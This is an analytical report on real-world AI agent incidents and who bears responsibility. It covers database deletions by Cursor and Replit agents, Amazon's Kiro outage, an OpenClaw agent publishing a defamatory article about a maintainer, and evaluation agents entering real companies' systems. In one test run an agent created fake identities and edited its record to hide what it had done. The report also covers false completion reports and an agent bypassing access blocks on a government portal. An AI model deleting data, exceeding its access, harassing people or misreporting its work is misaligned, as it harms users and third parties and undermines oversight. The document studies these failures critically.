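Even at face value, the confession shows less than Crane concluded from it. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. In its reply, the agent extended the git rule to databases by arguing that this deletion was worse, which is a reasonable moral point but does not show that it had a rule against the deletion. The rule against guessing did apply, but it only helps if the model recognizes an assumption as a guess before acting on it. If the agent thought the volume was part of staging, it made a factual mistake and did not knowingly destroy a live database.

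The agent apparently broke one of its instructions, so its conduct counts as a mild form of rogue behaviour under the definition used here. There is no good evidence that it recognised a limit and then disregarded it.

### Who could have stopped it, and who answered for it

Nobody could realistically have stepped in during those nine seconds, but PocketOS, Cursor and Railway had opportunities to do so earlier, when they decided what an agent could do without human involvement.

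PocketOS had stored a powerful token in a readable file and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane has a better excuse for the token than for the backups, because Railway had documented that wiping a volume would delete its backups. He does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands.

According to Crane, Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments, and it recommended human approval for privileged operations. Among the earlier complaints he lists about its agents is one from December 2025, in which a user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. A Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent. If Crane's summary is accurate, Cursor had reason to doubt those restrictions four months before the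 PocketOS deletion.

Railway had the clearest warning. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard. An earlier post by Abdelwahab had described the software behind the delay, which calculates a deletion time and schedules the volume for removal. Railway therefore knew that its API lacked a protection it had already built.

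After the incident, Railway described the command as part of a "legacy" API, but Railway's documentation still covered the command that month. The day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a new connection for AI agents that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Crane feared that the new connection would carry the same risks. Abdelwahab says it uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and the PocketOS agent had not used it. But a company that invites agents onto its platform should expect some of them to use the older API.

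Cooper had first replied to Crane on X that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had "evals for this", meaning tests of how an AI system behaves. He may have been thinking of Railway's own agent, which the company does test in this way. In his later statement to Leib, he blamed a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and called an endpoint that lacked the delay. He was right about the token and the endpoint, but Abdelwahab wrote in a post for Railway that agents often fail to distinguish staging from production. If that is common, Railway could have foreseen this deletion, and "rogue" makes it sound more exceptional than it was.

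Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of the model's own responsibility. He said he had contacted lawyers. Any claim might depend on contract terms that make the customer responsible. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor had commented publicly when The Deep Dive published its report.

In practice, Railway took more responsibility for the harm than anyone else. It restored the data, explained its part in public and repaired the API, though it was slow to start. Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes and got a reply, but Railway did not recover the data until two days later, when his post was already spreading widely. Crane later praised Cooper for acting the moment he found out, which is hard to reconcile with that earlier exchange.

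### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In an earlier case, the agent had a much clearer instruction. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the finished program. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. Huang (2026) recounts in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that Lemkin had written important constraints in capital letters and that the agent had worked tolerably for eight days. On the ninth day it deleted 1,206 records of business executives from the live database.

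Lemkin asked whether he could recover the deleted data. According to his posts, quoted by LatestLY, the agent said that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either fabricated the answer or not known what recovery options it had. The Stack quotes a written description of Replit's rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes.

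A less persistent user might have accepted the false answer and lost the data for good. The answer also spread to the OECD's AI incident monitor, where the entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still describes the data loss as permanent. The page labels its summary as AI-generated.

This agent also produced a confession. Tom's Hardware reports that it claimed to have "panicked instead of thinking" and scored the deletion 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes it as admitting that it had violated Lemkin's trust and instructions. But it was wrong that the data was beyond recovery, and the error made its own conduct look worse. People tend to believe a human confession partly because few of us admit to things that will get us fired or imprisoned.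 An agent faces neither consequence, so its account is no more credible because it condemns itself.

Huang also writes that the agent invented 4,000 user records to cover the damage. Intent to conceal would be easier to establish from what the agent did before and after creating the records than from the records alone, because coding agents often generate sample data so that a program has something to display.

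The Replit deletion looks more like rogue behaviour than the one at PocketOS, because the freeze directly prohibited the action. That reading remains uncertain because the published accounts do not establish whether the prohibition was still in the model's input. Huang describes a case in which an agent lost such an instruction. A researcher at Meta asked OpenClaw, an agent with access to her email, to suggest messages to delete but to take no action until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Her repeated commands to stop, sent from her phone, had no effect, and she eventually shut down the process by hand.

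In either case, Replit's software apparently did not enforce the freeze, which was an instruction in a conversation, and the agent could still write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He did not suggest that Lemkin should have written a better instruction. He offered Lemkin a refund and began separating development databases from production ones automatically. Fortune reports that Replit also improved its rollback system and was developing a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it touch live code.

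### Amazon's "user error"

Amazon responded very differently to an outage in December 2025. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025 and sold it to customers as well as using it internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had caused a long interruption to an AWS system. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

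| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to one customer system | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer's role had misconfigured access |
| Part played by AI | The agent acted without intervention | The same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action |
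| Missing check | The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access |
| Other incidents | An earlier outage involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false" |

The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in a region of mainland China. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that both incidents were "user error, not AI error".

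The rest of the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not specifically deny that Kiro deleted the environment or that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The company had also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Those statements and the newspaper's account can both be true. The engineer had too much access, and Kiro inherited that access and used it to delete the environment.

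Amazon's comparison with other tools is weak on one point, because Kiro reportedly chose deletion as its solution to a problem, whereas an ordinary tool deletes an environment when somebody tells it to. An engineer working by hand with the same access could have done the same damage, but would have had to choose it. In Amazon's favour, the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon has kept its internal review private. Cloud engineers also often delete an environment and rebuild it from a stored description, so the plan might have been sensible in another setting. No published account says that Kiro disobeyed an instruction. On the available evidence, this was a system-level failure caused partly by the agent's bad choice.

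"User error" is also an odd description here, because Amazon employed the user and had developed and deployed the tool. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions, and that it had a target for 80 per cent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If so, Amazon's own policies had made the engineer's mistake more likely.

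Amazon gave a similar explanation for later outages in its retail business, which Fortune (2026) reported in March. Internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", which makes sense only if "cause" means "fault". Perhaps the engineer should have checked the advice, but the advice still helped cause the outage.

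Huang offers another explanation for the Replit and Kiro cases. People approve tasks and software checks individual operations, but the harm appears only in the overall outcome. A record might contain 47 approvals without showing what the approved operations would do together. This is a weakness of approving one command at a time, especially in long tasks, but it does not explain the PocketOS deletion. In that case one command did the damage, and asking Crane first could have prevented it.

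### Whom the companies blamed

Masad blamed Replit's own agent. Railway, which hosts software but had not supplied the agent, blamed the agent and the customer's token but admitted faults in its API and token page. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the engineer. Commercial interest explains Railway's and Amazon's statements fairly well and Masad's less well, although he could only have shifted the blame to his customer, because Replit had supplied both the agent and the database.

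The repairs are a clearer sign of what the companies thought had gone wrong. Replit separated its databases, Railway delayed deletions and Amazon required a second engineer's review. These changes limit the damage an agent can do even if the model's decisions don't improve.

They were also the repairs these companies could make. Railway cannot retrain Anthropic's model, and its new delay does not make an agent less likely to search for a token that nobody gave it. Anthropic and Cursor are in the best position to determine how often Claude Opus 4.6 does this when it encounters a credential problem.

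## An agent that attacked a volunteer and had no known owner, 2026

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh. Unlike Jer Crane, who could name the companies whose products had deleted his database, Shambaugh did not know who was running the agent, which model it used or whose computer it was on.

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which has about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code on GitHub, the website that hosts it, by opening a pull request, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had caused a surge of poor proposals. The project had therefore begun to require that every change have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

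### The refusal and the article

The proposal came from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, noticed a row of crustacean emoji in its profile, which suggested that the account ran on OpenClaw. OpenClaw, the free software for running agents that deleted the Meta researcher's emails, connects a model of the user's choice to tools, a memory and a schedule.

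The change replaced one function with a faster one in three files. The agent reported that this cut the running time by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the pull request because he had meant the task for people. He explains that he had found the improvement himself and written it up as a "good first issue", a small job for newcomers to learn on. Writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

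The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog. In it, the agent claimed that Shambaugh had felt threatened by a capable machine and had closed the pull request out of insecurity, to protect "his little fiefdom". It called the refusal prejudice. According to Shambaugh, the agent presented invented details as fact and used personal information it had found elsewhere on the internet. The agent then posted a link to the article under the closed pull request.

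Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post from the same day, lists what the agent had done. It had looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, found that the project had accepted a 25 per cent speed improvement from him, and written what it called a "scathing" post about his hypocrisy. The lessons it listed included "Research is weaponizable". The agent wrote this account within hours, and several of the steps left public traces on GitHub, so it is better evidence of what the agent did than the confessions of the Cursor and Replit agents are of their actions, though it is no better as evidence of why the agent acted.

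The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending changes to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. He was unusually well placed to respond because he knew at once that an agent had written the attack, and he could spend hours that day writing a reply.

### What the operator said

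Six days after the article appeared, the person running the agent came forward anonymously. The operator, who was both deployer and user, described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh's fourth post quotes much of the statement. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's own files. The operator switched between models from several companies. They had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to look for projects, submit changes and answer comments, and to blog frequently so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages.

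The operator supervised the agent very little. By their account, most of their messages were short, such as "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not", given the lines around it. After the agent reported hostile reactions, they wrote "you should act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

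The operator also published the agent's character file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw adds this file to the model's input at every step, so its instructions should not have dropped out of the input, as Lemkin's code freeze may have done. In OpenClaw's default version, the agent is "becoming someone". In this version, it was important and a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. Under the heading "Don't stand down", they were not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it and to push back when necessary. The file also contained a few limits, including a recommendation of "charm over cruelty". Its "only real rule" was "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit." Everything else was "fair game".

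The agent may have written some of this wording itself, because OpenClaw lets an agent edit its character file and this file included an invitation to do so. The operator could not say when the passages about standing down and free speech had appeared. The agent had spent time early on on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there.

### What remains unverified

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives odds for each.

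| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without direction | 75% | The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and long posts followed one another faster than a person could have written them; the operator's statement agrees |
| The operator ordered or approved the article | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days, could have messaged the agent at any time and may have invented the statement and the file |
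| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot to, while posing as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen such an attack before, and one early estimate attributed 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook to humans posing as agents |

Much of the evidence in the first row counts against a human posing as the agent, but it does little to show that the operator was uninvolved. Shambaugh found from public GitHub data that the article appeared eight hours into the 59-hour run. If the operator had sent one sentence at that point telling the agent to retaliate, the public record would look the same. The better arguments for the operator's account are indirect. The operator had little reason to expect the article to attract attention, the agent attacked nobody else, and the apology would be odd if the operator had wanted trouble. Within two hours of the story going viral, somebody created a cryptocurrency named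 after the agent. This suggests a financial motive, although Shambaugh thinks strangers were more likely responsible.

Journalists were right to be cautious. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said that the information online was not enough to establish whether an autonomous agent was involved. A month later, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) still said that an agent had "allegedly" written the post. The messages between operator and agent would probably have resolved the question, but according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server when they shut the agent down.

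### Was the attack foreseeable?

If the operator ordered the article, they used software to defame someone and are clearly to blame. Blame is harder to assign if nobody ordered it, which Shambaugh thinks is the most likely case.

Shambaugh was surprised by how ordinary the character file is. People who want a model to misbehave usually have to write an elaborate prompt to get around its training, and this file contains no such prompt. That helps the operator, who had less reason to expect an attack from a few lines of swagger. It also raises a question for whoever trained the model, since other users could innocently write a similar file. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if asked on their own websites. But no outsider knows which model wrote this one, and a model might well agree if the request were for an "honest response to discrimination".

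However, the file was only one of the operator's choices. They also gave the agent a public blog, told it to write about its dealings on GitHub, published its posts without reading them, and told it to answer criticism without asking them first. Because maintainers refuse proposals every day, an agent told to push back was fairly likely to publish something unpleasant about one of them before long. The operator could have foreseen that, even if not this particular article. If the agent added the most combative lines to the file itself, the operator was less at fault, but they could still have checked the one-page file periodically.

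On the operator's account, the article looks more like a system-level failure in which the model also made a bad choice than like defiance. It could also count as rogue behaviour, because it seems to break the "only real rule". But the file contained several vivid encouragements to fight and one vague ban on being unpleasant, and it didn't specify which should prevail. The agent had clearly recognised that the task was for people, but that limit applied to code, not blog posts.

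Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario hardly matters, because either way personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. This is a sound warning to future targets, but it is less convincing on blame, since ordering an attack is much worse than failing to supervise an agent.

### Nobody to address

AI-generated falsehoods about Shambaugh appeared a second time in the same week, when the technology site Ars Technica published an article about his case with quotations he had never said or written. Within a few days, the site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. This happened quickly because the article had an identifiable publisher with a reputation to protect.

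The volunteer could write to the agent, MJ Rathbun, or use his own blog to appeal to its unknown owner. The information he needed was probably spread across several organisations.

| Party | What it would normally hold | Obstacle here |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Messages to the agent, its memory and character files | Anonymous, and later deleted the machine |
| Model providers | Requests sent to their own models, and the paying customer's details | Several companies, each with part of the record |
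| OpenClaw's developers | Probably nothing about this agent | Users run the software on their own machines |
| GitHub | Account details, code changes, comments and the blog | The public could see the activity but not the owner |
| Moltbook | The agent's posts and the X account used to join | It accepted unverified X accounts |

Shambaugh writes that finding out whose computer runs such an agent is impossible in practice. This was true for him, but a court could probably have ordered GitHub or a model provider to disclose any information it held about the operator. Getting a court order is slow and expensive, and a disposable email address might not have identified the operator. No single company could have shut the agent down permanently either, because the operator could have moved it to another model.

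The agent joined the argument about its owner's responsibility in a comment that Shambaugh quotes. It objected that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. That is wrong, because an operator can withhold the credential for publishing, require approval for each post or shut the agent down, as this operator eventually did. The comment also claimed that the agent had deployed itself, so it is not a reliable source of facts.

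### Agents of Chaos

The public has only one side's account of the relationship between owner and agent in this case. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed such relationships directly in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running the open model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, memory that lasted between sessions, an email account and access to a chat server. The agents had an unrestricted command line and could rewrite their own instruction files. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some as ordinary correspondents and some trying to make them fail.

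The study distinguishes an agent's owner, who configures it and can withdraw its permissions, from non-owners, who only talk to it, and from the provider of the model. The agents often confused these roles. Across eleven case studies, their failures included obeying people who did not own them, treating an impostor as the owner, disclosing sensitive information and spreading defamatory claims to other agents. An owner could therefore truthfully deny giving an order that the agent had treated as legitimate. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One agent, which had no tool for deleting messages, disabled its own email program to protect a secret and did not properly check that the information was gone.

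The study was exploratory, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do. The researchers also describe five unsuccessful attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email. They use the word "responsibility" only for people and institutions, and leave open how to divide it among them.

The results bear on how far MJ Rathbun acted alone. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely took the initiative and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed to run. These findings give some support to the suspicion that Rathbun's operator did more than they admitted. But the operator said they had explicitly told the agent to schedule its own work, which the researchers found such agents needed. The operator's reply "you respond, dont ask me" is also what one would expect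 from the owner of an agent that kept asking.

Shapira and colleagues judge that their agents could carry out limited tasks but could not reliably recognise when to hand over to the owner. If Rathbun had the same weakness, its habit of asking was a useful safeguard, and the operator had told it to stop asking.

### Could any division of responsibility succeed?

Somebody was responsible, but Shambaugh could not find them. If Tibebu and Shemtaga's claimed proof about highly autonomous agents is right, knowing the operator's name would not always be enough to assign responsibility.

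A simplified argument with invented numbers shows how such a result can arise. Suppose that a fair division of responsibility must meet three conditions: only those who contributed to the harm receive a share, nobody's share exceeds what their foresight can justify, and the shares add up to 1. If the largest justifiable shares are 0.5 for the operator, 0.1 for the model's developer and 0.1 for the makers of the agent software, they total only 0.7. The remaining 0.3, which corresponds to Matthias's responsibility gap, belongs to nobody, and a more thorough investigation will not change that unless it shows that someone could have foreseen more. As agents become less predictable, the justifiable shares shrink and the remainder grows.

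The Matplotlib case meets some of these conditions. Several parties contributed, and if the operator is telling the truth, the agent chose its target and wrote the article without direction. If posts by strangers' agents on Moltbook influenced the character file, there may also have been contributors nobody could identify. The condition on foresight is less of an obstacle to accountability here, because the operator could foresee the general kind of harm, decided that nobody would check the posts, and could have stopped the agent at any moment.

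The demand that the shares add up to the whole is also doubtful, because blame has no fixed total as a bill for damages does. Two people who plan an attack together can each be fully to blame, and a careless operator can be only slightly to blame without anyone taking the rest. Without that demand the simplified argument fails, although Matthias's worry about harm that nobody could foresee remains. The claim is more plausible for large groups of agents with many owners, where each person might foresee almost nothing of the combined result. In this case there was one agent, and it had told its one operator that people were angry.

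### What better records would have shown

Shambaugh called for rules to identify agents, trace their owners and make operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce those rules. The same month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents. Shapira and colleagues report that its priorities include agent identity and authorisation. Each of the records under discussion would have provided different information about MJ Rathbun.

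An agent identifier, like a car's number plate, is a public label that a register links to an operator, whose name can stay confidential until there is a complaint. If the agent had carried one, Shambaugh could have reached its operator through GitHub on the first day, and the article might have come down before many people had read it. The identifier would not have shown whether the operator had ordered the article.

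With signed delegation, the operator writes a statement of what the agent may do and until when, then signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The agent presents the statement when it acts, and anyone can use a matching public key to check that the operator signed it and that nobody has altered it. Shambaugh had proposed a similar check when he asked anyone claiming the agent to post an agreed code from one of its accounts to prove they controlled it. A signed statement in this case would probably have covered fixing code and blogging about it, since the operator had asked for both. The operator would then have struggled to argue that the article was outside the agent's remit, unless the statement had excluded posts about named people.

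An action log would have done the most to settle the dispute over blame. To be useful, it has to include timestamped records of the owner's messages, the model's full input and output, every command, and every edit to the character file. The entries between the refusal and the article would have shown whether the operator intervened and which model wrote the text. Earlier entries would have shown who added "Don't stand down". The software that runs the agent has to produce the log, because agents' own reports can be false, as *Agents of Chaos* found.

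A log on the operator's machine would have been lost with the machine. Someone else would need to keep a copy, or at least a digital fingerprint of each entry. A fingerprint reveals later tampering but cannot restore deleted text. Many users would reasonably object to someone else holding a copy, since a personal agent's log may contain their emails and medical bills. This operator had deliberately spread the work across several companies so that none could see all of it.

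A person who runs free software at home could leave all of these measures out. They would work only if sites such as GitHub refused agents without an identifier, and an agent can evade that by claiming to be human. To catch it, a site would have to ask its human users to prove they are human too, and many volunteers contribute to open-source projects under pseudonyms that they have good reasons not to link to their real names.

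## Agents that entered outside systems during tests and routine research, 2026

MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the machine that held the fullest record of what the agent had done. AI companies keep much better records of their own agents, but when some of those agents entered strangers' computers in the spring and summer of 2026, nobody read the relevant logs for weeks or months.

The intrusions happened in two ways. In some, a tester told an agent to attack practice targets, and the agent attacked real ones because the practice network had a live internet connection. In another, OpenAI gave an agent an ordinary research task, and the agent got past the blocks on an Australian government website to look for the answer, though nobody had asked it to attack anything.

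### Practice attacks on three real organisations

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can carry out a cyberattack. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers often switch off the filters that protect the public version to measure what the underlying model can do. That is safe only if the exercise takes place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from outside systems. Specialist firms such as Irregular, which worked for Anthropic, build some of these environments.

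On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs a Claude model had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

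In every run, Anthropic told the agent in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The prompt set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag. The machines could in fact reach the internet, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. By Anthropic's account, the models used a connection that was already open, although Fortune (2026) wrote that they "broke out" of their environment.

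| Model | What it did | What its output showed about the target | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Entered a company that shared its name with the fictional target; took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real; in two, reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | It continued the attack |
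| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour | Noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation | It continued, and used one security firm's credentials to go further |
| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Treated the target as simulated, then concluded that it was real | It stopped |

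### What the models recognised

The best excuse for all three models is that they were falsely told in the prompt that they had no internet access. A model that then found a company's website could reasonably treat it, at first, as part of the exercise. Exercises of this kind often include realistic details, so a realistic target was weak evidence that anything had gone wrong.

That excuse weakened as the Mythos 5 run went on. The agent needed an account to publish its package, and at one point it tried to obtain money for a phone number to register one. Anthropic concedes that a human participant would probably have realised by then that the registry was real. The agent's output included two reasons for thinking it was not. The agent did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections as secure, and the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Its training text presumably ended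 earlier, so the correct date looked staged. The agent never revisited this conclusion, even when automated scanners at real companies began to install the package.

Mythos 5 had therefore stated the limit correctly and then decided, on poor evidence, that it did not apply. The model's output treated the limit as irrelevant to a simulation, so this does not amount to rogue behaviour as defined here. But it is more than an innocent mistake, because we would blame a person who talked themselves into such a belief without checking it. Anthropic also says that the agent's conduct fell short regardless of what it believed.

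Opus 4.7 comes closest to rogue behaviour. Anthropic concludes that models that recognised a system as real and kept going did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But its description of the four runs records that reasoning in only two. In the published account of the other two, the model recognised that the target was real and continued its attack, and no justification is given. The transcripts may support Anthropic's broader conclusion, but it has withheld most of them to protect the companies concerned. It promised to publish a redacted transcript of the package run and was arranging for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review all the transcripts.

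Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped, but warned that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight because the newest model had one run, in a different scenario, and the clue that prompted it to stop may have been plainer than any the other models encountered. The machine it had entered before stopping belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise.

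### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This convincingly explains how the agents reached the internet, but less convincingly explains what Opus 4.7 did once its output had identified the target as real. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the distinction, since it can fix a network setting much faster than it can retrain a model it already sells.

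The operational failure involved both companies. Irregular built the environments and chose the fictional company name, which turned out to belong to a real company, and Anthropic wrote the prompt. Neither knew about the open connection, according to Anthropic, and either could have found it by checking the network beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", following the engineering custom of the blameless postmortem, in which investigators look for causes without accusing anyone.

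That does not establish who was supposed to close the connection, although it is generous to the contractor and a sensible way to get repairs made. "Misunderstanding" suggests that the two firms had different ideas of what the environment was. Irregular was conducting its own investigation. Based on what it has published, Anthropic probably deserves the larger share of the blame. It told its models something it had not checked, relied on that claim to run them without the usual filters, and had held the first incriminating transcripts since April.

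Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to interrupt them, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and suspended all cyber tests that day. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. When it published, it was still trying to get a response from one of those organisations.

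In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security software company Black Duck says that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". His employer profits from that view, but the six runs support it. No attack was stopped except by one model that chose to stop, and it had already broken in by then.

### How often it happened in 122 British runs

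Company disclosures are weak evidence of how often agents behave like this. The law firm Lowenstein cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but many of those runs presumably had no open connection, so the figure does not show how often agents behave this way when they have one.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test.

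| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8 per cent is uncertain even for this test. If the runs had been independent, chance alone would leave a plausible range of about 4 to 15 per cent, but they were not. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left there. Most of the 19 actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

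The absence of incidents in the other five models' 44 runs is also weak evidence. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still complete nine runs without an incident about one time in eight.

Some features of the test probably raised the rate. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. AISI notes that agents sometimes went beyond the scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave third parties alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI says it cannot estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and the figure should not be read as a rate for agents in ordinary use.

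In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

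The editing is much better evidence of concealment than anything in the Replit case, because it came after a challenge and changed what the challenger could see. It does not prove that the agent recognised the maintainer as a real person, because an agent that believed the project was part of the exercise would also have had to deceive a maintainer it thought was fictional. The technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that its actions affected real people. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such unsanctioned conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

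AISI had no contractor to share the blame with, and it did not try to blame the models' developers. No agent escaped a sandbox, and AISI itself chose to allow internet access and leave out the filters. It admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. The timing makes this harder to excuse, because the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had publicly described its own agents' attack and one day after Anthropic had identified what Mythos 5 did with the software package. Neither AISI nor Anthropic says whether Anthropic had warned AISI by then.

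AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test, so the behaviour could continue for up to three days. It is now adding such monitoring and narrowing network access.

### A research task on the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent that entered the Australian website to research medical spending, not to do a hacking exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in parliament.

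The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Services Australia portal that reports statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database records that the agent bypassed repeated access blocks, reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI told Services Australia, a government agency, that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and had created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials.

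| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
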